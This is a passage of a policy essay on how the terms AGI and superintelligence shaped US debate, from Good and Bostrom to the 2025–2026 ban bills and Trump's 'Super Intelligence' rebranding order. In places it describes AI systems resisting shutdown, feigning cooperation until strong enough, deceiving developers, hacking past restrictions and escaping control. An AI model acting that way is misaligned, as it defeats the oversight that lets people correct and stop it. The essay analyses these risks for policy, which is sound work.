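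Security specialists have also begun to adapt the definition of AGI. At a workshop described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), participants argued that definitions based on benchmark scores were a poor guide to strategic risk. They preferred to ask whether a system could automate much of research and development, work independently for long periods or affect military outcomes. A government could use these criteria to decide what to prepare for without first agreeing whether a system was AGI.

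### Did the term create the race?

Washington would almost certainly have treated AI as part of its competition with China even if nobody had used the term AGI, because the rivalry came first. The Commission had been reporting on China for more than two decades before it recommended an AGI programme. China announced its goal of leading in AI in 2017, and the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in 2022. Soon afterwards, the senators Leach discusses were contrasting American and Chinese AI.

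But the idea of AGI did change the kind of race people imagined. Countries can compete in AI for decades, as they do in trade, with one ahead in chips and another in robots. The Manhattan Project, by contrast, had to produce a particular weapon. AGI gave the Commission a similarly specific goal, although its definition did not make clear when the country would have reached it. The idea of AGI also made coming first seem more important. Kuiken wanted the United States to be the "first mover", and RAND's participants recommended more drastic action when they thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage.

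The AI Now Institute extends its criticism of AGI to the belief that AI is essential to America's global dominance. This criticism fits the Commission's report well but the hearing less well, because Torres made the same argument about superintelligence and Clark made a similar one about "powerful AI", which he thought companies could build by late 2026 or early 2027. These arguments share the expectation that a very powerful system will arrive soon and give its owner a large advantage. AGI is the best-known name for such a system, but the same arguments could have been made using other names.

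The idea of AGI also brought the fear of losing control of AI into debates about China. At a hearing on competition, Krishnamoorthi and Tokuda asked what would happen if the winner couldn't control its own AI. This concern is a reason to be careful about racing, but the Commission still recommended a race.

The recommendation could also have been self-fulfilling, in the way Fisher and Severini describe. An American programme modelled on the Manhattan Project would have given Chinese leaders a strong reason to start their own.

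## Superintelligence as something to build or to ban

Meta and Microsoft both have teams whose stated aim is to build superintelligence. More than 50,000 people have signed a statement calling for a ban on building it, and Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill that could send violators to prison. The people who developed the idea expected such a machine to be extremely useful and extremely dangerous, which helps explain why companies and campaigners both use the word.

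### Good, Bostrom and the dangers that came with the idea

In a 1965 paper, the mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

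Good wanted people to build an ultraintelligent machine, and began his paper by claiming that humanity's survival depends on building one soon. James Barrat reports in *Our Final Invention* (2013) that Good later changed his mind and suspected that "survival" should have been "extinction".

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word "superintelligence" in papers from the late 1990s, and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* made it widely known. He defined it as any intellect that greatly exceeds people's cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Bostrom turned Good's explosion into a simple formula:

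rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the next improvement. While people do the research, optimisation power grows fairly slowly. Once the system does most of the research on itself, optimisation power grows with its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially. But if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel out and intelligence grows linearly. The case for an intelligence explosion therefore depends on recalcitrance, which nobody knew how to measure.

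Bostrom argued that rapid self-improvement could give the first project to achieve it a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to let it dominate the world. People could also lose control of the system. Bostrom argued that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, and that most goals would give it a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. It might also behave well until it was strong enough to stop cooperating.

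Members of Congress later repeated two of Bostrom's concerns when they worried that China might reach AGI first and that nobody would be able to control it, though they mostly used the term "AGI" rather than "superintelligence".

### OpenAI's four-year plan

In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI published a short essay, *Governance of superintelligence*. They thought that within ten years AI could exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest companies. They proposed an international agency, like the one that inspects nuclear facilities, to oversee projects above some threshold of capability or computing power. They also suggested that leading developers might agree to limit how much the best models improve each year. Models below the threshold would be exempt from these restrictions.

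This threshold suited OpenAI because all its products at the time were presumably below it. But the proposal would also have put inspectors in OpenAI's laboratory if the company's plans succeeded, so self-interest does not fully explain it. The essay rejected a ban, arguing that stopping superintelligence would be risky and difficult because its benefits were large and the cost of building it was falling.

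Two months later OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control such systems. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. In the announcement, OpenAI explained that it had chosen "superintelligence" over "AGI" to stress a much higher level of capability. This is unusually good evidence of why a term was chosen, because OpenAI gave its reason at the time and mentioned the alternative.

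The choice also fits the team's research. Developers usually train a model partly on people's judgments of its answers, which stops working if people can't tell whether an answer is good. The team imitated this problem by having a model about as capable as GPT-2 supervise the much stronger GPT-4. With an adjusted training method, GPT-4 performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks, much better than its supervisor but below its own full ability. A team worried only about systems at a human level would have had less reason to run this experiment. Still, Leike had been working on how people could supervise more capable systems long before the team was named.

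Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded their team less than a year into its four-year plan. Leike complained that safety had come second to "shiny products". Despite its name, the team never received the computing power it had been promised, according to Fortune.

### Safe, personal and humanist

In June 2024 Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence. Siegler, in *The Endless Rebranding of AI*, suggests that he wanted to make his intentions clear before other companies took over the word "superintelligence". By adding "safe", the company made a promise about how its system would behave but did not change the definition of superintelligence. Investors gave the company $1 billion within three months and valued it at $32 billion the following spring, though it had no product. They could tell the company's purpose from its name, but Sutskever's record as a researcher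 probably mattered more to them.

Meta followed in the summer of 2025 with Meta Superintelligence Labs. It bought a large stake in the data company Scale AI for about $14 billion and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he wanted to give everyone in the world "personal superintelligence". He said other laboratories instead wanted to automate all economically productive work. He expected many people to use personal superintelligence for fairly simple things in their own lives.

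Zuckerberg's word "personal" is a promise that everyone will have the system. This responds to Bostrom's worry about a decisive lead, because no one person would have an advantage. But Meta would presumably still train the models and run the computers, so Meta itself could have the lead. Giving everyone a superintelligence also would not prevent loss of control, and it could make misuse worse. Zuckerberg still relied on Good's idea, since he said that early signs of models improving themselves had brought superintelligence "in sight".

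Within days, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's consumer AI work, began talking about "humanist superintelligence". He meant AI that would help with problems in energy, education, medicine and food, rather than superintelligence for its own sake. Siegler notes that Microsoft's contract with OpenAI still barred it from pursuing AGI, and suspects that the new phrase gave Microsoft a way to work on the most advanced models anyway. The phrase would have been a weak legal defence, because a machine that surpasses people at nearly everything would also be an AGI under OpenAI's definition.

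Microsoft gained the right to pursue AGI in October 2025, and Suleyman announced a superintelligence team soon afterwards. He described systems aimed at particular problems, with limits on their autonomy, and gave medical diagnosis as an example. This changes the definition, because Bostrom required superiority in virtually all domains. A program that diagnoses illness better than any doctor and can do little else would fit Suleyman's description but not Bostrom's.

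Siegler dismisses all of this as marketing. That seems too strong for Microsoft, because narrower systems would carry less risk of losing control if the company really limited itself to them. The claim is easier to accept for Meta, because its Llama models had fallen behind and it had a reason to spend heavily on researchers whatever it called the new laboratory.

### The statement of October 2025

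On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*. The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* quotes the statement, which calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would last until two conditions are met. There must be a broad consensus among scientists that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, as well as "strong public buy-in". In a copy of the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a note above the text describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" and lists dangers including economic obsolescence, the loss of civil liberties and human extinction.

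AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 signatories at the launch. Future of Life Institute (2025) reported over 15,000 later that day, and Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000, including five Nobel laureates. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, signed. So did Prince Harry, Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, and Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

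Targeting superintelligence probably helped bring these people together. The Institute's release contrasts superintelligence with "AI tools", which it says could help people flourish, so someone who wanted better medical software could sign without contradiction. The Institute's 2023 open letter had asked laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, which would have delayed products companies were already planning. But AI also improved a great deal between the two letters, and people may have signed the later one simply because they had become more worried.

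Signatories disagreed about whether the statement called for a ban. The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI warn superintelligence could trigger human extinction* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and only asked for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". The text allows both readings because it calls for a prohibition but includes conditions for lifting it, which Russell emphasises.

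Neither condition includes a way to tell whether it has been met. The statement doesn't specify which scientists count or what share of them makes a consensus, and "buy-in" could mean a referendum or a good opinion poll. This vagueness is acceptable in a petition, but a law would have to settle these questions.

### From a petition to a criminal offence

In September 2025, three weeks before the statement, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced Congress's first bill on the subject, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of advanced AI to submit their systems to a federal testing programme before release. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a developer that refused could be fined $1 million a day, and officials would have to study options including nationalisation.

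The bill defines superintelligence but doesn't ban it. Officials would look for signs of it in the models they tested, and Congress would decide what to do. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, a supportive analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, praises the bill's focus on loss of control, weapons, attacks on infrastructure and models that scheme against their developers. Most of these dangers also appear in definitions of "frontier AI", so using the rarer term "superintelligence" did not lead the senators to a very different list.

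In March 2026, Sanders quoted the October statement in the findings of a bill to halt construction of new AI data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *AI Data Center Moratorium*). In August he wrote to Altman, Zuckerberg and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, asking them to pause development. He quoted their safety pledges and warned that the Senate would act if they did not pause, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Bernie Sanders just told three AI CEOs to stop building*.

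On 23 September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit their plans to the department before building an advanced system and get its approval before releasing one. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but it had little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress.

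Some people who shared the sponsors' fear thought the bill went too far. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, who praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Casar has since discussed a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI.

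In a Senate speech on 1 December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again asked Congress for a pause and a ban. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports that he compared AI to an unsafe toy and said the government would investigate a manufacturer whose toy had killed children.

### Could anyone enforce the ban?

The definitions become less demanding as they move from books and petitions into bills:

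| Definition | Standard | Range | Other ways or conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (1965) | Far surpasses any person | All intellectual activities | None |
| Bostrom (2014) | Greatly exceeds people | Virtually all domains | None |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) | Significantly outperforms all people | Essentially all cognitive tasks | None |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025) | Matches or exceeds people | Most domains or tasks | Must also work autonomously for long periods and potentially be able to change itself in ways that escape control |
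| Sanders–Casar bill (2026) | Matches or exceeds people | A broad range of domains or tasks | A system able to disempower humanity also counts |

Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a ban on AI that can "match or exceed" human ability. This is much closer to the usual meaning of AGI than the wording in news reports, which described a ban on AI that "exceeds" human ability. The ban also covers systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach that level.

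The scale in Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, by Future of Life Institute co-founder Anthony Aguirre, shows the gap. Aguirre reserves "superintelligence" for systems that outperform the combined expertise of humanity. He calls AI that does a range of tasks at about the average human level "human-competitive", and gives OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5, both released in 2024, as examples. A prosecutor could argue that the bill's definition covers such models because they match people "across a broad range of domains or tasks".

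The bill also bans any system with a "precursor characteristic", meaning any one of six traits that could lead to superintelligence. These include helping people design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving people, getting around restrictions to hack into computers, and modifying the system's own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece in a libertarian magazine, objects that today's models already qualify. One of the six traits is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the sponsors said in their own press release that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI".

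Reason also mentions a recent estimate by the testing organisation METR that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Whether doubling the pace counts as "greatly" accelerating research is debatable, but a court might not have to decide, because automating the research is enough by itself.

Sanders and Casar might reply that they intend the bill to stop today's most advanced models, which would be a coherent policy but fits poorly with the rest of the bill. If the leading models already have a forbidden trait, the permanent ban applies to them and the new department would have few advanced systems left to approve. Casar has also said that he wants AI to produce medical breakthroughs, and a model capable of that might well be able to help with AI research too.

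The criminal penalties make the vagueness more serious. According to Reason, they cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. Developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, so a researcher could break the law without knowing the model had a forbidden ability. A jury would have to decide whether starting the training run was reckless.

The stricter definitions are hard to apply before a system exists. To prove that a system met the definition in the October statement, an inspector would have to show that it significantly outperformed everyone on essentially all cognitive tasks. A laboratory could dispute this by naming a few tasks at which some person was still better. By the time nobody could name any, it might already be too late to control the system, if Bostrom is right. A ban on development therefore has to rely on some earlier sign, such as a dangerous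 ability, computing power or a building.

Each of these signs has drawbacks. Officials can easily tell whether a company is building a data centre, so Sanders's March bill would be the simplest to enforce, but it would hold back all AI, including medical AI. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill uses training compute to decide which developers must submit models, so it would work even if nobody agreed on what superintelligence was. However, Kaplan's figures on Anthropic's training runs suggest that the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations would miss some of the best models. An ability such as automating AI research is the sign most closely tied to the danger, and a law could define it more carefully than the Sanders–Casar bill does. For example, the law could limit the share of a laboratory's research that a model completes without human help, and let outside inspectors measure that share.

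An American ban would also leave laboratories in other countries free to continue. The bill directs the new department to seek international agreements with the State Department's help, but the pause at home would not depend on them. Casar said some people in the industry object to this, and the objection is strongest for anyone who thinks the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the rest.

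### A better term than AGI?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a different response to the fear of a decisive lead. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who was then at Scale AI. They expect that if one country seemed about to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. They call this threat "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and want governments to keep the standoff stable through clear warnings and more openness about data centres. They treat both an AI Manhattan Project and a general pause as extreme options.

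Hendrycks and colleagues argue that "AGI" is too vague to guide such a policy because people use it in many ways and AI's abilities are uneven. In 2024, models could solve complex physics problems but could not reliably count the "r"s in "strawberry". A system might threaten national security and still not qualify as AGI because it couldn't fold clothes or drive a car. There would be no clear moment when a company had achieved AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues think "superintelligence" is more useful because it refers to systems vastly more capable than people at virtually all tasks.

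The argument about uneven abilities is weaker than it looks, because a system that couldn't fold clothes might also fail to be superintelligent if "virtually all tasks" includes housework. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this in their abstract by mentioning only cognitive tasks, but many definitions of AGI do the same. The real advantage of "superintelligence" is the word "vastly" in its definition. Two experts could disagree about whether a system equals a person, but they would probably agree about one that was far ahead in every science. The term is therefore good for naming the outcome that governments want to prevent, but it doesn't specify when they should act.

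A common objection to building policy around superintelligence is that governments that wait for it before acting will miss dangerous systems below that level. A model could help terrorists make a virus while remaining worse than most people at running a business. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did not have to surpass humanity at everything to do so.

Hendrycks and colleagues largely accept this objection. They want policy decisions to depend on three abilities: highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. The first two would be dangerous if criminals had them, long before superintelligence existed, and the third could lead to superintelligence. Supporters of a ban can similarly reply that the October statement doesn't prevent governments from regulating weaker systems in other ways. The objection is strongest against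 a government that treats a ban as a substitute for such regulation.

### Builders who want limits

Wang helped write a strategy for containing the race, then joined it by leading Meta's superintelligence work. Giella reports that in November 2026 Wang warned that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", or over a system a thousand times smarter than people in every field. Meta could build a constrained system somewhat smarter than people without contradicting that warning.

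On 30 November Altman and Brockman made a similar distinction in the essay *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that the leading laboratories agree on limits to how much smarter than people AI may become. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that laboratories would need safeguards in place before each step up. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

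Altman and Brockman argued that even a perfectly aligned AI could be a problem, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". They also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. This goes further than OpenAI's position in 2023, when they and Sutskever argued in an essay that stopping superintelligence would be too risky and difficult. But they had already suggested a shared limit on yearly progress in that essay.

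The proposal partly overlaps with the October statement, since both would make developers show that a more capable system was safe before they built it. They differ mainly in who decides. The statement requires the agreement of scientists and the public, while Altman and Brockman addressed their proposal to the laboratories. The proposal also commits OpenAI to little until its competitors accept it. A sceptic could see it as an attempt to prevent stricter laws such as the Sanders–Casar bill, but a company that wanted to slow down without falling behind its competitors would also have to start by asking them to agree.

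A limit on how far AI may exceed human ability also needs a measure that can compare AI with people. Pachocki's proposed measure, text prediction, is easy to calculate, but Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people are worse at it than even fairly small language models. By that measure, AI surpassed people years ago, when it was obviously not superintelligent. The laboratories could still use text prediction to hold their models to a common limit, but they would need other evidence to determine how far above human ability that limit was.

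## Super Intelligence as the US government's name for AI

President Trump's order of 29 September 2026 made "Super Intelligence" (SI) the executive branch's name for all AI. The name covers both the machines that Bernie Sanders wants to ban and email spam filters. The order did not change the legal definition of AI, so it is a good test of the effect a new name can have on its own.

### From a complaint to an order

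Trump had disliked the word "artificial" for at least fourteen months. Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, traces the complaint to July 2025, when Trump launched his administration's AI Action Plan. Trump said that the technology was not artificial but "pure genius", and that he really wanted to change the name. In December 2025 he suggested "supreme intelligence" while signing an order that directed the Justice Department to fight state AI laws.

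He returned to the idea on 19 September 2026, when he opened a poll on Truth Social, his social network, with options that included "Superior Intelligence", "Extreme Intelligence" and "Supreme Intelligence". Three days later he told the United Nations General Assembly that American documents would use "Super Intelligence" from then on, and that he hoped other countries' documents would too.

Poll results for the name were mixed. Walker (2026), in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, reported on the day of the speech that "superior intelligence" had won at least one poll. According to Stanciuc, "super" beat "superior" in a vote after the speech, with 65% of more than 50,000 votes. If the vote did follow the speech, Trump's followers were approving a name he had already announced.

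On the day of the speech, Michael Drager, a deputy assistant secretary of state, emailed staff telling them to change every reference to artificial intelligence in "our documents and positions" to "super intelligence", according to Lee (2026) in *US diplomats told to use term ‘super intelligence’ not ‘artificial intelligence’*. The email went only to the bureau in charge of American missions to the UN and other international bodies. The next day Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, used the new name at the UN Security Council.

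### What the order requires

A week after the speech Trump signed order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The law firm Wiley (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, goes through its parts:

| Subject | Effect of order 14434 |
|---|---|
| New letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents | Agencies must write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" |
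| Statutes | Keep the term "artificial intelligence" unless Congress amends them |
| Existing regulations, contracts, grants and presidential orders | Stay the same unless an agency or the president changes them |
| Meaning of "Super Intelligence" | Same as "artificial intelligence" in an existing statute |
| Future legal definition | The science adviser must propose one within 60 days |

The order also commits the executive branch not to "acknowledge" the old terms "in any applicable setting". Taken literally, this could mean that an agency should ignore a letter that asks about AI. But the policy applies only as far as the law permits, so an agency presumably couldn't refuse a records request because the writer used the old name.

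Kratsios's proposal was due by 28 November. He had to suggest wording for a federal definition of Super Intelligence, consider whether it should replace the existing definition of AI, and recommend any further steps for the president. It is unclear whether he delivered the proposal. Even if he did, it would have no legal force unless Congress passed it, so the borrowed definition still applies.

### Why a spam filter is Super Intelligence

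The borrowed definition is in the U.S. Code (*15 U.S.C. § 9401, Definitions*). It covers any machine-based system that, given objectives that people set, can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments". The system takes in information about its surroundings, turns it into a model through automated analysis, and uses the model to work out options.

A modern spam filter meets this definition of Super Intelligence. People give it the objective of keeping out junk mail. It learns from past messages what junk looks like, predicts whether a new message is junk, and decides which folder to put it in. The definition closely resembles the OECD's, so the police licence-plate readers that Krafft and colleagues wanted a definition to cover now also count as Super Intelligence.

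This meaning has almost nothing in common with the older one, except that both would include a machine far beyond the best human minds. The terms differ in print by capitalization and a space, but they sound the same in speech, and journalists do not always distinguish them. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), the fullest survey of the change, spells Trump's term as one word in its headline.

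Using "Super Intelligence" as the name for all AI makes a sentence such as "Congress should ban superintelligence" ambiguous. It usually means that companies should be stopped from building machines far more capable than people, but in the government's sense the ban would also outlaw spam filters and satellite navigation. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled their bill to ban superintelligence the day after Trump's UN speech, and Roll Call described its target as "one type of AI". The bill would permanently ban superintelligence but only pause the development of other advanced AI, which federal officials following the order would also have to call "Super Intelligence".

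The bill has its own definition, so the order would not mislead a court. The ambiguity matters more in speeches, petitions and headlines, which rarely include definitions. An opponent could say that Sanders wants to ban "super intelligence" and let listeners assume he means the chatbots they already use.

The phrase "a dialogue on super intelligence" is similarly ambiguous. Such a dialogue between the United States and China could be about keeping control of machines smarter than people, the use of AI in weapons, or trade in ordinary software. Someone who knows only the older meaning would assume the first, and might wrongly think the two governments were addressing the risk of extinction. A translator would also have to choose between the Chinese terms for AI and superintelligence. The name alone no longer shows how ambitious the talks are, but negotiators can avoid most of this confusion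 by listing their topics.

### The case for the new name

The White House has given two main reasons for the change. The first is that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", as Trump said at the UN. The second is that the old name understates what AI can do. According to Stanciuc's summary, the White House fact sheet on the order says the old name implies that the tools merely copy human thinking. The order adds that American technology now far exceeds what people envisioned when the term first came into use. The computer scientist John McCarthy used the term in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop at Dartmouth College.

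Both reasons have some merit. "Artificial" can mean made by people, as in artificial light, or fake, as in artificial flowers. McCarthy presumably meant the first, but the second is common enough that other people probably hear it too, not just Trump. A name from 1955 might also give a poor idea of today's best models.

Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, defended Trump's term and his reasons for it in an October interview, according to Hendrix. Guy Zidkia, who runs the company mylo AI, told Giella that the industry is already moving from specialised programs to more versatile ones, and he thinks the new name "acknowledges the direction" of this change. He is defending the name as a forecast, which is close to some experts' criticism of it. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reports that they consider the term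 more aspirational than accurate.

The main weakness in the White House's case is that its reasons concern only some of the systems it names. The order justifies the name by saying that "today's frontier systems" do much more than imitate or automate parts of human intelligence, but it applies the name to every system that meets the statutory definition of AI. The name would still be an exaggeration if it covered only the most capable models, but the order's reasons would then apply to everything it named.

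### The critics' case

Some critics say the name is advertising. The order is good evidence for this, because it states that federal terminology should reflect the "limitless opportunities" that AI creates for Americans. The paragraph that sets out the policy mentions AI's promise and potential but none of its dangers.

The timing also supports the charge. Walker notes that Trump pushed for a new name during protests over data centres and growing worry about jobs. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had just warned that AI was improving quickly in ways they did not fully understand. Trump's advisers feared that public distrust of AI would hurt Republicans in the midterm elections. In the speech introducing the name, Trump compared warnings about AI to a "hoax" and said of super intelligence, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in."

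Trump was already complaining about the word "artificial" in July 2025, so politics doesn't fully explain the new name, though it may explain why he acted when he did.

A more serious criticism is that the name blurs a term people need for a specific danger. In the Talking Points Memo opinion piece *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), Jason Blazakis argues that Trump has entered a debate about whether AI will lead to utopia or disaster. Optimists such as the investor Marc Andreessen expect increasingly powerful AI to bring major advances in science and prosperity. The writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect a superintelligence to cause human extinction if people build it before they know how to control it. Blazakis writes that the word evokes doomsday for people who share that fear.

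If officials call every AI product "superintelligence", warnings about superintelligence could start to sound like warnings about everyday software such as email. The word could also make harmless software sound menacing to people who have heard those warnings, which would weaken the view that the name is simply good publicity.

Trump was probably looking for a word that sounded impressive, since the alternatives he put to his followers, "superior", "extreme" and "supreme", had no established meaning in debates about AI safety. It seems unlikely that he set out to take the word "superintelligence" away from people who worry about extinction. Walker found it unclear whether he meant to invoke the existing concept, and the White House did not immediately reply when she asked. The name can cause confusion whether or not he intended it to.

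Trump has still mentioned danger since adopting the name. He urged care in the UN speech that introduced it, and on 4 December he said that AI was "indeed super", but that it might sometimes be "too super" and people had to be a little careful with it.

### Who uses the name

According to Giella, federal officials have mostly complied. The State Department issued the most detailed rules. *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) describes an internal cable that extended the change to emails, speeches, websites and official titles, but not to legal language or historical records.

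Even so, many federal documents mix the two names. The State Department's web page on Pax Silica, a project to strengthen the AI supply chain, introduces it as the department's "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. The Energy Department announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but six of the twelve Office of Science projects it listed have "AI" in their names, including MAESTRO (Multi-agent AI Expert for Subsurface Reasoning and Optimization).

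The White House was slow to adopt its own term. On 8 October Trump declared that anyone who still said "artificial intelligence" was "THE ENEMY". Raw Story's *Trump's rebrand escapade hits 'enemy' speedbump within the White House* (2026) relayed an Axios report that his own staff still used the old term. The White House web page with the fact sheet about the new name still had menu links to "AI.Gov" and "Lead the World in AI".

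Some officials treat the name as a matter of loyalty, or at least joke as if it were. On 13 November a telecommunications failure grounded flights across the country, and a reporter asked the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, whether AI might be responsible. "We call it 'SI' around here, remember," Mullin replied, and added that he couldn't rule anything out.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops voluntary standards for AI, says it is working to use the new term in its communications. This could matter more than a change to a press release because companies build procedures around NIST's documents. Wiley warns of complications if federal language diverges from international standards, state laws and companies' compliance programmes.

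Dickey sees the practical problem as managing two vocabularies that may refer to the same systems in some settings but not in others. If an agency asks bidders to list any "SI" in their products, a company selling payroll software with a simple fraud detector might answer that it has none, because its product is nowhere near superhuman. But the fraud detector probably counts as SI under the order's definition. The agency could prevent the mistake by printing the definition on the form.

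Some of Trump's allies in the technology industry quickly took up the name. Hendrix reports that Elon Musk said he would rename SpaceXAI, the AI unit of his rocket company, "SpaceXSI", and that Mark Zuckerberg used the new term when he presented Meta's quarterly results. Zuckerberg's use of the term is weak evidence that the order changed anyone's language, since Meta had named a laboratory after superintelligence more than a year earlier. Musk's proposal is stronger evidence, because he made it within days of the order and it would change an existing name. But SpaceX is a large government contractor, so he had a reason to please the White House whatever he thought of the word.

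On 30 September California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", whatever "rebranded or different terminology" the federal government adopted. According to *Gavin Newsom desafía a Trump* (Carrasco, 2026), his reason was that a new name neither reduces AI's risks nor improves its regulation. That is true, but it also suggests that the federal name does little direct harm. A better argument for the order is that California's AI laws use the old term, so state officials would gain nothing from a second one.

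Trump's order doesn't apply to Congress. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, guaranteed on 1 December that from 2027 Congress would also refuse to call AI "SI", except when referring to a frontier language model near or past "the high bar of super intelligence". That would keep roughly the older meaning of the term.

### Policies that came with the name

The Trump administration announced several AI policies at about the same time as the new name, but the name did not cause them. The most prominent was an accord with technology companies, which the White House announced on the same day as the order.

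It is slightly unclear how the accord relates to the order. Stanciuc reports that Trump posted two pages under the order's title, and that the second carried his signature and those of six technology leaders: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk and Huang. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) describes the accord as separate from the order. Compton's account is more plausible, because company executives have no role in signing a presidential order, and Trump may have posted pages from both documents.

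*Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary framework under which companies regulate themselves. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The executives had come to the White House soon after OpenAI cancelled the release of its newest model over safety concerns and after a series of revelations about AI escaping control. These events explain the safety agreement much better than the new name does.

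Several of the administration's policies have a close predecessor from before the UN speech:

| Policy | Under the name "AI" | Under the name "SI" |
|---|---|---|
| Beating other countries | The Action Plan of July 2025 aims for "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance | Trump says that "whoever wins Super Intelligence wins", and that America leads China |
| Voluntary cooperation with companies | Order 14409 of June 2026 sets up a voluntary framework for frontier models | The accord of 29 September |
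| A special body for AI | Trump calls for an "AI Force" in September 2026 | Trump announces a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October |

Order 14409 had also ruled out mandatory licensing, as Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports, so the government preferred cooperation before it adopted the name "Super Intelligence".

The "Force" is the clearest case because Trump called for it before his UN speech, and its name then changed along with the technology's. Carter (2026) reports in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead it, with Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as members. Putting an intelligence chief in charge may well affect which risks the group studies. But that effect would come from the choice of leader rather than the name, since Trump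 could also have chosen Clayton to lead an "AI Force".

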